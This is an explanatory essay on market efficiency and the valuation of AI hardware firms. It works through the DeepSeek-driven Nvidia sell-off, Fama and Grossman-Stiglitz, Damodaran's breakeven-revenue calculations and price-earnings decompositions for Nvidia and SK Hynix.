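# Market efficiency and the pricing of AI hardware firms: do share prices reflect expected earnings from AI demand?

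## What would it mean for AI chip stocks to be priced correctly?

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and for companies that sell AI hardware, most of those profits are years away. Their share prices therefore depend on forecasts of how much AI the world will use and how many chips that will require. The standard account of how well prices incorporate such forecasts is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect available information, so nobody can reliably earn more than a fair return for the risk they bear.

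On Monday 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell by just under 17 per cent. Its market capitalisation (share price times number of shares) shrank by $593 billion according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, or by $589 billion according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Either figure was the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors were reacting to the release of an AI model by DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, which said the model cost a fraction of what rival models cost. "It could mean less demand for chips," said Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at the investment firm Annex Wealth Management. Either investors had learned something true about Nvidia's future profits, or they had mispriced the shares, on that Monday or in the months before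 it.

### How money reaches AI hardware firms

An AI hardware firm is a company whose profits depend on selling chips, memory, networking, chip-making equipment or servers for AI. Few of these firms deal with the people who use AI. Users pay AI companies such as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. AI companies rent computing power, mostly from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Hyperscalers buy accelerators, chips built for the calculations that AI models need, chiefly from Nvidia. Nvidia designs its accelerators and pays TSMC in Taiwan to fabricate the chips and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to supply high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the accelerator. These manufacturers buy machines from equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands.

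Anthropic, at the upper end of this chain, disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a stock-market listing. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Two quarters earlier, its sales had not covered its computing bill. It also raised $65 billion from investors in late May. Anthropic has signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, about 28 years of computing at the second-quarter rate of spending, and it cannot cancel 70 per cent of them. Contracts on that scale make sense only if revenue grows enormously, but Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

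Further down the chain, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to late October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, and smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses for the rest, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's own supply commitments rose during the quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times the quarter's revenue.

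So companies down the chain have fixed obligations, while the payments at the top can stop. Orders can also overstate demand. Wang and Chen (2026) warn in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that customers may place duplicate orders during a shortage, which produces revenue that disappears once supply catches up. They also note that demand comes from a few hyperscalers and AI developers, so a change of plan at one or two of them affects every supplier below.

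This structure explains how DeepSeek's release could affect the share price of ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machinery. ASML fell 7 per cent that Monday, while Broadcom and Marvell, which help hyperscalers design their own chips, fell 17.4 and 19.1 per cent. The same news can also help some firms and hurt others. *CrossAlpha* (2026), a benchmark for research on links between stock markets, assumes that a surprise rise in memory demand at SK Hynix helps equipment suppliers, foundries and accelerator makers, and hurts firms whose main input cost is memory.

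### The efficient-market hypothesis

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and added at once that this definition is too general to test. A test needs a statement of the return that investors should expect. Write p for today's price, r for the return over the next period and Φ for the information that the price should reflect. Then:

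E(next price | Φ) = p × (1 + E(r | Φ))

E(… | Φ) is the average outcome that someone who knew Φ would forecast. The actual price will differ from the forecast, but under the hypothesis the differences average zero, and a trader who knows only Φ cannot predict whether the share will do better or worse than its expected return.

Fama sorted the tests of the hypothesis into three forms according to what Φ contains.

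- In the weak form it contains past prices. If the weak form holds, studying the chart of Nvidia's share price gives a trader no advantage.
- In the semi-strong form it contains everything public, such as company accounts and news. An investor who reads Nvidia's results after their publication is then too late to gain from them.
- In the strong form it contains private knowledge too, so that even a hyperscaler's manager who knew next year's chip orders could not profit by trading on them.

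Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms of the efficient market hypothesis, and only limited evidence against the strong form. He also called the hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true.

The DeepSeek episode fits poorly with a strict reading of the semi-strong form. DeepSeek made its R1 model public on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the model's popularity had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

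Under all three forms of market efficiency, a share can be priced correctly and still turn out to be worth more or less than its price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip maker's share will be worth $200 if demand for AI keeps growing and $50 if it stalls, and that the best available evidence puts the chance of growth at 60 per cent. Ignoring the return investors expect for waiting, the efficient price is $140. The share will end up worth $60 more than that if demand grows and $90 less if it stalls. If news then lowers the chance of growth to 44 per cent, the efficient price drops to $116, a fall of 17 per cent, about the size of Nvidia's. If demand grows after all, the share will rise to $200 and the earlier fall will look like a mistake, even though every investor reasoned well.

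Chip sales after the fall are therefore weak evidence about whether it was justified. Taboga finds that demand for accelerators did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, but that could have happened whether investors had panicked or had sensibly allowed for a risk that did not materialize. The hypothesis requires only that expectations be "unbiased", the term used in Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets*. This means that over many forecasts they are too high about as often as too low, so a single outcome cannot reveal a bias.

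### The joint hypothesis problem

In *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, Cochrane and Moskowitz give the modern statement of the theory as price equals expected discounted payoff. We can't directly observe the payoff that investors expect or the discount rate, which is the yearly return they require for holding the share. The discount rate converts future money into today's value.

Suppose a firm will pay its owners nothing for ten years and has a market value of $463 billion today. That price is consistent with investors expecting the firm to be worth $1,000 billion in ten years and requiring a return of 8 per cent a year. It is also consistent with investors expecting $1,439 billion and requiring 12 per cent. An analyst who expects $1,000 billion and thinks so risky a business should return 12 per cent will value the firm at $322 billion and call the market price 44 per cent too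 high. The analyst may be right, if investors do require 12 per cent and are too optimistic about the firm's future value. But if investors require 8 per cent and expect $1,000 billion, the price is right and the analyst's discount rate is wrong.

Later returns do not settle whether a share was priced correctly. If it returns 8 per cent a year over a decade, an analyst who assumed a fair return of 12 per cent will record a shortfall of four points a year and conclude that the share was overpriced, while a colleague who assumed 8 per cent will record none. Every test of market efficiency also tests a model of fair returns, so a failed test may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Fama accepted it as unavoidable in any test of the theory.

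Wang and Chen apply the problem to AI shares. They write that a share that looks expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst's model may misjudge risk or omit growth options, meaning the value of businesses that the firm could enter later. The same problem affects claims that AI shares are fairly priced, because those claims also assume a discount rate.

Sudden moves raise the same difficulty. If investors in the imaginary firm come to require a return of 10 per cent instead of 8, its value drops from $463 billion to $386 billion, again a fall of 17 per cent, even though forecasts of its future worth haven't changed. DeepSeek's release could have lowered Nvidia's share price in this way if it made the whole industry's profits look riskier. But a rise of two percentage points in one day would be a very large change in a required return, and this explanation would need independent evidence that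 such a change occurred.

### Why prices cannot contain everything

Even if investors agreed on the discount rate, perfectly correct prices may be impossible in principle. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices cannot be perfectly informative if information costs money, because if they were, nobody would have a reason to pay for it.

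In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the return on a risky asset has two parts, one that traders can pay to learn in advance and one that nobody can. Informed traders buy on good news and sell on bad, which pushes the price towards what they know. The other traders infer what they can from the price. Random changes in the supply of the asset blur this signal, because uninformed traders cannot tell whether the price rose because informed traders were buying or because less of the asset was on offer.

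Remove that noise and the price reveals everything the informed traders know. Each of them would then do just as well by not paying, so all of them stop. Once nobody pays, the price carries no news, and a single trader who did pay would profit. Neither situation can last, so a market with perfectly informative prices has no equilibrium. With noise, the market settles at the point where paying and not paying are equally attractive, and the price misses a definite fraction of what a trader could have learned:

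1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the learnable part of the return, c is the cost of learning it, a measures traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.1, the price fails to reflect 22 per cent of the variance of the learnable part. Halving the cost reduces this to about 11 per cent. Extra noise makes the price less informative, but it also makes research more profitable, which draws in more informed traders. In this model the two effects cancel exactly.

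Fama had treated free information as sufficient for market efficiency but not necessary. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that it is necessary, though they said they were trying to redefine the idea of an efficient market, not destroy it. In their version, prices reflect information up to the point where finding more would not be worth the effort.

This argument makes the week between DeepSeek's release and Nvidia's fall less strange. Anyone could download R1 on the first day, but engineers needed time to judge whether DeepSeek's cost figures were sound and what they implied for accelerator orders. Taboga notes that the figures were mostly DeepSeek's own and that later analyses cast doubt on them. But the argument only explains why prices miss information that is expensive to gather, and a few weeks of expert work cost almost nothing compared with the sums at stake in Nvidia's shares. An error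 of hundreds of billions of dollars needs a further cause. One possibility is that well-informed traders cannot bet against the crowd or find it too risky, which Wang and Chen list among the reasons that bubbles persist.

### Fundamentals and hype in one price move

A repricing is fundamentals-driven if it matches a reasonable revision of expected profits or of the discount rate. It is hype-driven if attention, extrapolation from past gains or trading pressure causes it without such a revision. Trading pressure includes sales by investors who borrowed to buy shares and must raise cash as prices fall. The joint hypothesis problem means that a range of revisions can be reasonable, because careful people will use different discount rates.

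Knowing that real news moved a share price is not enough to tell whether the new price is correct. Investors can respond to a true report by moving the price three times as far as the report warrants, and frightened sellers can happen to stop at the right price.

Most large moves probably contain some of each. If a careful analyst would have cut an estimate of Nvidia's value by 10 per cent on reading about DeepSeek, then a fall of 17 per cent was mostly driven by fundamentals, and fear and forced selling explain the other seven points or so. That calculation assumes that the price was right before the fall. Five days earlier, AI shares had rallied sharply on the announcement of Stargate, a private plan that President Donald Trump said would put $500 billion into AI infrastructure. If that rally went too far, part of the fall on Monday 27 January only reversed the excess. Such a correction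 fits neither definition neatly, since no reasonable forecast changed and some holders merely gave up an unreasonable one. Judging whether Monday's price was right therefore also involves judging the price on the Friday before.

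## How does a forecast of AI demand become a share price?

To judge whether Nvidia's share price was right on the Friday before the DeepSeek fall or on the Monday of the fall, an analyst needs an estimate of the company's value that does not come from that price. The usual tool is a discounted cash flow valuation, in which the analyst forecasts the cash that owners will receive and uses a discount rate to convert it into today's money. The formula is short and undisputed, but different forecasts produce values for Nvidia that differ by trillions of dollars.

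### From one future payment to a growing stream

A payment of C that arrives in n years is worth C / (1 + r)^n today, where r is the discount rate, also called the cost of equity in the case of shares. If r is 9 per cent, $100 due in one year is worth $91.74 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth $42.24.

A firm can pay its owners every year, so its value is a sum of many such terms. Suppose the first payment, a year from now, is C, and each later payment is larger than the one before by a constant rate g. Then the value V is:

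V = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)^2 + C(1 + g)^2/(1 + r)^3 + …

Multiplying this sum by (1 + g)/(1 + r) moves every term one place along, which leaves the same sum without its first term. So V × (1 + g)/(1 + r) = V − C/(1 + r), and solving for V gives:

V = C / (r − g)

The formula works only if g is smaller than r. Over the very long run, g also can't exceed the growth rate of the economy, or the firm would eventually outgrow it. A firm that will pay $10 next year, with g at 4 per cent and r at 9 per cent, is worth $200. Only $75 of that comes from the first ten payments, and the other $125 comes from payments more than a decade away.

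Owners do not receive all of a firm's profit, because a growing firm has to keep some of it to invest. Return on equity (ROE) is the yearly profit divided by the capital that owners have put into the firm or left in it. If new investment earns the same return as old, growth at rate g requires the firm to keep a fraction g/ROE of its profit. A firm with an ROE of 10 per cent must keep 40 per cent of its profit to grow at 4 per cent a year, and can pay out the other 60. Profit itself equals revenue times the net margin, which is the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. Finally, C is next year's payment and the accounts give this year's revenue, so one year of growth comes in as well. Together:

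value = revenue × net margin × (1 − g/ROE) × (1 + g) / (r − g)

This is the value of a mature firm that has finished its period of rapid growth. Nvidia has not, which takes one further step.

### The revenue that would justify $5 trillion

In *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, Aswath Damodaran (2025), who teaches finance at New York University, used the formula to solve for the revenue that would justify a firm's market capitalisation, called the breakeven revenue. He chose revenue because accounting choices affect it less than they affect profit, and because an analyst can compare it with the size of the market the firm sells to. Damodaran has published several valuations of Nvidia, whose shares he bought in 2018.

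Nvidia had reached a market capitalisation of $5 trillion a few weeks earlier. Damodaran's other inputs were these:

- g is 4 per cent, his estimate of the economy's long-run growth including 2.5 per cent inflation.
- r is 9 per cent. The average large US company had a cost of equity of about 8 per cent in November 2025, and his slides, *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, add a point for Nvidia's higher risk.
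- The net margin is 53.01 per cent, Nvidia's figure for the latest twelve months.
- ROE is 64.44 per cent, Nvidia's average over five years.

Nvidia keeps $53.01 of every $100 of revenue as profit. It has to reinvest 6.2 per cent of that profit to grow at 4 per cent a year, which leaves $49.72 for owners, or $51.71 after a year's growth. Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate (r − g), which is 0.05, gives $1,034. Each dollar of yearly revenue therefore supports a little over ten dollars of market value, and a market value of $5 trillion requires yearly revenue of $483.38 billion.

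That figure assumes Nvidia has the revenue already. If it needs five years to reach that revenue, investors must earn their 9 per cent a year while they wait. Damodaran assumes they receive 2 per cent of the market value each year in cash. The other 7 per cent has to come from a rising share price, so in five years the firm must be worth $5 trillion × 1.07^5, or about $7 trillion. Breakeven revenue rises in the same proportion, to $483.38 billion × 1.07^5 = $677.97 billion.

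Damodaran doubted that Nvidia could keep such high margins, because rival chip makers would compete for its customers, while TSMC and the hyperscalers would press for a larger share of the profit. At Nvidia's margins, about $10 billion of revenue supports a market value of $100 billion. A firm with a net margin of 5 per cent and an ROE of 10 per cent, which Damodaran associates with well-run discount retailers, would need $160 billion of revenue to support the same value. AI hardware firms include both server assemblers and chip designers, whose margins differ, so equal amounts of AI demand can be worth very different amounts to their shareholders.

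### What a small change in the inputs does

The table starts from Damodaran's figures for a mature Nvidia and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Value of $483 billion of yearly revenue | Revenue needed for $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 trillion | $483 billion |
| r rises from 9 to 10 per cent | $4.2 trillion | $580 billion |
| r falls from 9 to 8 per cent | $6.3 trillion | $387 billion |
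| g falls from 4 to 3 per cent | $4.2 trillion | $576 billion |
| g rises from 4 to 5 per cent | $6.2 trillion | $389 billion |
| Net margin falls from 53 to 40 per cent | $3.8 trillion | $641 billion |
| ROE falls from 64 to 32 per cent | $4.7 trillion | $518 billion |

The cost of equity and the growth rate matter so much because the denominator is the difference between them, r − g, which is only 5 percentage points. Widening it to 6 points cuts the value by about 17 per cent, the size of Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025. Narrowing it to 4 points adds about 25 per cent. Halving ROE lowers the value much less, since a firm this profitable needs to reinvest very little.

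Four days after the fall, Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) made the same point, that small changes to the growth and discount rates could easily take a trillion dollars off Nvidia's value. The change needed is a little larger than "small" suggests. Nvidia was worth nearly $3.5 trillion before the fall, and in this formula r − g has to widen from 5 points to 7 to reduce that by a trillion.

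In September 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds, to which investors add a premium for the risk of shares to get the discount rate r, rose from 4.75 to 5.29 per cent (Damodaran, 2026, *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows*). If r had risen by the same 0.54 points and nothing else had changed, the mature Nvidia in the table would have lost almost 10 per cent of its value. US share prices as a whole held up that month. Earlier in the year, Damodaran had attributed their resilience to profits that beat expectations and to higher forecasts for 2027 and 2028. Another possible explanation is that investors expected more inflation, which raises both bond yields and the growth of revenue in dollars, so that r and g rise together and the gap between them stays the same. Because of the joint hypothesis problem, we cannot separate these explanations using share prices alone.

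### What everyone else would have to spend

Nvidia can reach the breakeven revenue of $678 billion only if its customers spend that much, and they need enough demand from their own customers to justify the spending. The steps below give rough numbers for this, and each holds only if its assumption is correct.

1. Data centres keep their present 93 per cent share of Nvidia's sales, which makes $630 billion.
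2. Hyperscalers keep buying 56 per cent of that, as they did in the quarter to late October 2026. They would then pay Nvidia about $350 billion a year.
3. Half of hyperscalers' capital expenditure goes to Nvidia. Their total would be about $700 billion a year.
4. Nvidia has 60 per cent of the market for AI chips, so that market is worth $1.05 trillion a year.
5. Chips cost a fifth of what sellers of AI products take in, so sales of AI products and services come to about $5.25 trillion a year.

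The one-half share in the third step is a guess based on two figures that are not exactly comparable. Nvidia's latest sales to hyperscalers are $240 billion at an annual rate, while forecasts that Insurance Journal (2026) reported in January put the capital expenditure of the four largest hyperscalers at about $475 billion for the year. If those four spent more than forecast, Nvidia's share of the total is smaller and the spending needed is larger. The last two assumptions come from Damodaran's teaching slides, in which a chip market of $500 billion requires $2.5 to $3 trillion of AI sales.

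Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, estimates actual AI sales at about $250 billion in November 2026, counting the annualised figures released by leading AI companies. Sales would have to more than double every year for four years to reach $5.25 trillion by 2030.

The fifth step is the weakest. Anthropic spent 48 per cent of its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, although that bill also covers buildings, electricity and the cloud companies' own profit. If AI companies could spend 40 per cent of their revenue on chips instead of 20, the sales needed would halve to about $2.6 trillion. But that would leave much less for the AI companies' shareholders, so a high share price for Nvidia is partly at odds with high share prices for the AI companies. On the other hand, the chain leaves out chips that earn money indirectly. Meta, for instance, uses accelerators to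 place advertisements, and none of that income counts as sales of AI.

The formula also treats the $678 billion as a yearly amount that grows by 4 per cent for ever, so hyperscalers must keep replacing and adding chips at that rate after they have built their data centres.

### Possible, plausible, probable

Damodaran applies three tests to the breakeven revenue. It is possible if it is smaller than the total market for what the firm sells. It is plausible if the growth, the margin and the investment behind it fit together. A firm that multiplies its sales without investing fails this test, and so does one that keeps a 40 per cent net margin when its gross margin, before overheads and taxes, is barely higher. The breakeven revenue is probable if the whole story has a reasonable chance of coming true.

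When Damodaran wrote, Nvidia's market capitalisation had fallen to $4.3 trillion. To justify that price, Nvidia needed about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of about 26 per cent a year. Damodaran judged this possible and plausible but not probable, because he expected competition to reduce both growth and margins. By late October 2026, Nvidia's sales were running at an annual rate of about $463 billion. Among the world's twelve most valuable companies, the chip designer Broadcom needed the second-fastest growth to justify its price, after the car maker Tesla, while the oil company Aramco needed less than 1 per cent a year.

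The third test is flawed if an investor applies it strictly, because an efficient price is an average over possible outcomes and can be well above the most likely one. If an imaginary firm has a 20 per cent chance of being worth $15 trillion and an 80 per cent chance of being worth $2.5 trillion, its fair price is $5 trillion, leaving aside the return for waiting. But the firm has only a 20 per cent chance of ever earning the revenue that justifies that price, so an investor who applied the test strictly would reject a fairly priced share.

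Damodaran's method is to replace each important input with a range of values and compute a range of valuations. In a June 2026 interview, published by excessreturnspod as *Full Transcript*, he recommended this as a cure for overconfidence. His slides *AI's Winners, Losers and Wannabes* show that he used it for Nvidia in 2023. His central case was revenue of $267 billion in 2033, and he varied the operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) between 30 and 50 per cent. Some combinations supported the share price at the time, but they needed both extraordinary growth and extraordinary margins.

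### The big market delusion

Investors can apply these tests carefully to one company at a time, pass every company, and still arrive at prices that cannot all be right. Damodaran calls this the big market delusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales of AI accelerators will reach $1 trillion in 2030, and that investors pay share prices that make sense if Nvidia takes 70 per cent of the market, Broadcom 25 per cent, and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, 20 per cent. Each forecast has respectable defenders, but together they come to 115 per cent, so although nobody can say which, at least one of the shares is overpriced.

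Large new markets attract overconfident founders and investors, according to Damodaran's slides, who point to the size of the market and play down the competition. His first case is internet retail, which made up half a per cent of retail sales in 1999. Yet 289 internet companies went public that year, and their shares rose by an average of 90 per cent on the first day. A crash followed. The forecast that people would shop online was correct, but most of those companies were not worth their prices.

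In AI, he applied the argument mainly to the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In late 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion on annual revenue of $13 billion, and Anthropic at $350 billion on $7 billion. He estimated that investors valued the whole industry of model developers at $1.5 trillion or more, while its revenue was less than $100 billion.

Uncertainty about which firm will win does not justify high prices for all the candidates, although defenders of such prices often argue that it does. If four firms have equal chances of winning a market worth $1 trillion to the winner, each is worth $250 billion, and the four prices add up to $1 trillion. Uncertainty about the winner changes how investors should divide that total, but does not increase it.

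Two other objections are stronger. The delusion concerns competitors, and many AI hardware firms don't compete with each other. Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix are at different stages of one supply chain, so a dollar that a hyperscaler spends can appear in the revenue of all three. Adding up their breakeven revenues and comparing the sum with AI spending would count that dollar three times. The argument also needs a ceiling on the size of the market, which optimists and pessimists disagree about. In the June 2026 interview, Damodaran accepted a future AI market of five or six trillion dollars, though not the $26 trillion in the prospectus of SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI developer xAI. Five or six trillion is about what the chain of calculations above requires to justify a market value of $5 trillion for Nvidia.

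His doubts had moved to the profitability of AI services. Each additional use requires chips, power and water, so he expects gross margins to stay low, unlike those of ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Low margins at AI companies need not hurt Nvidia for some years, because customers pay it when they build the data centres. In the long run, though, customers who earn nothing from chips will stop replacing them.

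### How one analyst's estimate moved

Damodaran's successive valuations of Nvidia show how much an informed estimate can change. In September 2024 he valued the shares at $87, while they traded at $106. He expected the AI chip market to reach $500 billion in about ten years, and Nvidia to hold 60 per cent of it with an operating margin of 60 per cent.

In the week of the DeepSeek fall he revised this on his blog, Musings on Markets. He argued that AI would divide into two markets. In one, cheap models would be good enough, and competition among many firms would keep prices low. In the other, businesses and governments would still pay for products that needed heavy investment in chips. Because part of the demand would go to the cheap market, he cut his forecast of AI chip sales in 2035 from $500 billion to $300 billion. He kept Nvidia's market share and margin the same but raised its initial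 cost of capital, the average return that its shareholders and lenders require, from 10.5 to 11.8 per cent. His estimate of Nvidia's value fell to $78 a share.

Damodaran cut his forecast of the market's size by 40 per cent, but his estimate of Nvidia's value fell by only 10 per cent. The revision did not cover Nvidia's other businesses, such as chips for games and cars, and he had also added a quarter of new results, which probably pushed the estimate up. The 10 per cent fall therefore does not isolate the effect of DeepSeek, and comparing it with the 17 per cent fall in the share price proves little. His estimate was also far below the share price before and after the news. At $123, the price he quoted after the fall, the shares still cost 58 per cent more than he thought they were worth.

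In *Nvidia*, Brian Colello (2025), an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, kept his estimate at $130 a share after reading the same news, because he doubted that the big cloud companies would pause their plans. The price after the fall lay between the two estimates. Anyone who calls that price irrational first has to explain why one of these analysts was unreasonable.

Damodaran acted on his view by selling the rest of his Nvidia shares in two instalments, having already sold half in the summer of 2023 and another quarter in the summer of 2024. *Top Valuation Expert Says AI Market Needs 'Trillions In Revenue'* (Mishra, 2026) quoted him in January 2026 as saying, "You need too much to go right to break even." Mishra dates the last sale to the end of 2025, while Damodaran's post of November 2026 places it "earlier this year". In the same post, he concedes that selling early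 cost him money but says he has no regrets.

By then his estimate had risen a long way. Nvidia's share price fell steeply in November 2026, and during the fall the board asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to step down. In *The Cost of Human Frailty*, Damodaran (2026) considered how Huang's departure affected the firm's value. He holds that such an event matters only if it changes the cash that owners will receive or the risk they bear, both of which enter the formula. A report in Chinese, 金融界's *市值崩了2万亿，英伟达(NVDA.US)到底了吗？* (2026), gives his valuation as $4.8 trillion, against a market capitalisation of $3.52 trillion. He had placed an order to buy the shares again at about $140, roughly 30 per cent below his estimate, which implies an estimate of around $200 a share.

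In 22 months, his estimate rose from $78 to around $200, and the share price went from well above it to well below it. Most of the change came from his forecasts, since the share price was only about a fifth higher than after the DeepSeek fall. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales exceeded the $300 billion he had expected from the entire AI chip market in 2035.

### What separates Damodaran from Morningstar

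Morningstar was more optimistic in mid-2026, when *This US AI champion's stock is too cheap to ignore* put the fair value of an Nvidia share at $280, with a good case of $420 and a bad case of $180. In the central case, Nvidia's market share drops from 80 per cent to 68 per cent by 2030 as Google and Amazon use more chips of their own design, and its gross margin stays above 70 per cent. In the good case, it loses no market share and its yearly revenue reaches $1 trillion by 2030. The bad case follows if more customers turn to custom chips or if demand for AI disappoints.

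Damodaran's formula can convert these prices into the revenue they require. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares, so $280 a share means a market capitalisation of $6.7 trillion. With his inputs and a four-year wait, that requires revenue of about $850 billion in 2030. Morningstar's numbers give a similar figure. If 80 per cent of the market brings in $1 trillion, the whole market is worth $1.25 trillion, and 68 per cent of that is $850 billion. The $420 case fits less well, since it needs nearly $1.3 trillion by the same method. To reach that price with $1 trillion, Morningstar must be assuming faster growth after 2030, a higher margin or a lower discount rate.

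Morningstar's forecast differs from Damodaran's valuation of January 2025 mainly in the size of the market. Damodaran assumed a $300 billion market and a 60 per cent share, which gave Nvidia $180 billion of AI chip revenue in 2035. Morningstar's central case gives it more than four times as much in 2030. The market shares are much closer, at 60 per cent and 68 per cent, and the margins are nearly the same, because a gross margin of 70 per cent leaves an operating margin of 60 per cent after moderate spending on research and administration. Much of the gap in market size arose because Morningstar's estimate came 18 months later, and spending on AI chips grew faster in that time than Damodaran had expected.

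His November 2026 estimate of around $200 is a fairer comparison, and it falls inside Morningstar's range. Adding two percentage points to the cost of equity would be enough to lower a valuation from $280 to $200. So would assuming a market share of just under 50 per cent instead of 68, and that assumption depends on how many accelerators Google and Amazon are expected to build for themselves.

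## Have prices followed earnings, and can the earnings forecasts be trusted?

Nvidia's profits have grown far more than its share price since the DeepSeek sell-off. Over the whole boom, the two have moved together only some of the time. An analyst can see when they did by treating the share price as forecast profit per share multiplied by the amount investors pay for each dollar of that profit.

### Price as profit times a multiple

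The forward price-earnings ratio, or forward multiple, is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts forecast for the next twelve months. It follows that:

price = forecast profit per share × forward multiple

If forecast profit rises by 50 per cent and the multiple falls by 20 per cent, the price rises by 20 per cent, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which shows how much each part contributed. The rise in forecast profit adds 0.405 and the fall in the multiple subtracts 0.223, so the log price rises by 0.182.

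The split is true by definition, so it can't show that a price is right, but it does show whether the optimism or pessimism is in the earnings forecast or in the multiple. The forecast covers one year, and the multiple reflects everything else: growth after that year, how long the profits last, and the discount rate. For a mature firm, the valuation formula that Damodaran used reduces to a forward multiple of (1 − g/ROE) / (r − g), or about 19 with his inputs for Nvidia. The multiple should be higher than that for a firm whose profits will grow quickly for many years, and lower for one near the top of a boom.

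### Nvidia from 2023 to 2026

Published forecasts change daily and differ between data providers, so the table divides the share price by four times the latest quarter's profit per share, a cruder multiple that anyone can check. Figures from before June 2024 are adjusted for Nvidia's ten-for-one share split.

| Date | Share price | Revenue, latest quarter | Profit per share, latest quarter | Price ÷ annualised profit |
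|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $21 | $6.1 billion | $0.057 | about 90 |
| November 2023 | $50 | $18.1 billion | $0.37 | 34 |
| November 2024 | $146 | $35.1 billion | $0.78 | 47 |
| November 2025 | $187 | $57.0 billion | $1.30 | 36 |
| Late November 2026 | $146 | $115.8 billion | $2.70 | 14 |

Revenue also rose steadily between these dates, from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. From the first row to the last, profit per share rose 47-fold and the price sevenfold. The multiple rose in only one of the four intervals, between November 2023 and November 2024, when profit doubled and the price nearly tripled. In log terms, about 30 per cent of that year's gain came from the multiple and the rest from profit. In the last interval, profit doubled again and the price fell by more than a fifth. Nvidia's share price was the same in November 2026 as two years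 before, although profit per share was three and a half times as high.

Investors who bought Nvidia shares in February 2023 paid 90 times past profit (first row), but only about 17 times the next year's profit, because the company earned $1.19 a share in the fiscal year that was just beginning. Analysts at the time forecast far less. A high multiple of past profit is therefore not enough to show a bubble, since the shares can still be cheap if profits grow fast enough.

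Forward multiples show a similar pattern in the later years. Axios' *Everything is coming up roses for the AI trade* put Nvidia's at 23 in December 2025, against 140 for Cisco, the network-equipment maker, before the dotcom crash. By 19 October 2026 Nvidia's was about 18, according to an updated version of Landoni and Wang's *AI Bubble* (2025). The multiple for the S&P 500 index of large US companies was 19.0. Investors were thus paying about as much for a dollar of Nvidia's forecast profit as for a dollar of the average large company's.

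Nvidia then raised its forecast, and its shares kept falling. The company expects revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in the fiscal year to January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Revenue this fiscal year should be about $424 billion if the last quarter matches Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion, and 75 per cent growth would bring it to about $740 billion. That is more than the breakeven revenue Damodaran calculated for a market capitalisation of $5 trillion, and it would come nearly three years sooner. Yet in late November the company was worth $3.52 trillion, or about nine times the profit implied by its outlook at a net margin of 53 per cent.

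The mature-firm formula implies that, at a multiple of nine, if investors believed the outlook and required a return of 9 per cent, they expected profits to shrink afterwards by about 2.5 per cent a year for ever. If they expected the usual growth of 4 per cent, they must have required a return of more than 14 per cent. They may also have doubted the outlook, or they may have priced the shares too low, as Damodaran thought when he placed his order to buy.

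### A memory maker

By contrast, the share price of SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, grew by a factor of 3.7, from 173,900 won at the end of 2024 to 651,000 won at the end of 2025. Its yearly net profit grew by a factor of 2.2, from 19.8 trillion to 42.9 trillion won. In log terms, about three-fifths of the rise in the share price came from higher profit and two-fifths from a higher price-to-earnings ratio.

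SK Hynix and Samsung are the two largest companies in the Korean market. In *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts* (June 2026), Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Acadian, noted that Korean share prices had tripled in a year while their forward multiple, the ratio of price to forecast earnings, had fallen. Forecast earnings must therefore have more than tripled, which more than accounts for the rise in prices.

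A falling price-earnings ratio is less reassuring for a memory maker than for most firms, because memory chips from different makers are close substitutes and their prices swing with shortages and gluts. SK Hynix lost about 9 trillion won in 2023, so it had no price-earnings ratio then. If a memory maker earned 10 in a boom, 1 in a slump and 5 in an average year, and was worth 60 throughout, its ratio would be 6 at the top of the boom and 60 at the bottom of the slump. Investors who buy memory shares because the ratio looks low will therefore tend to buy at the peak.

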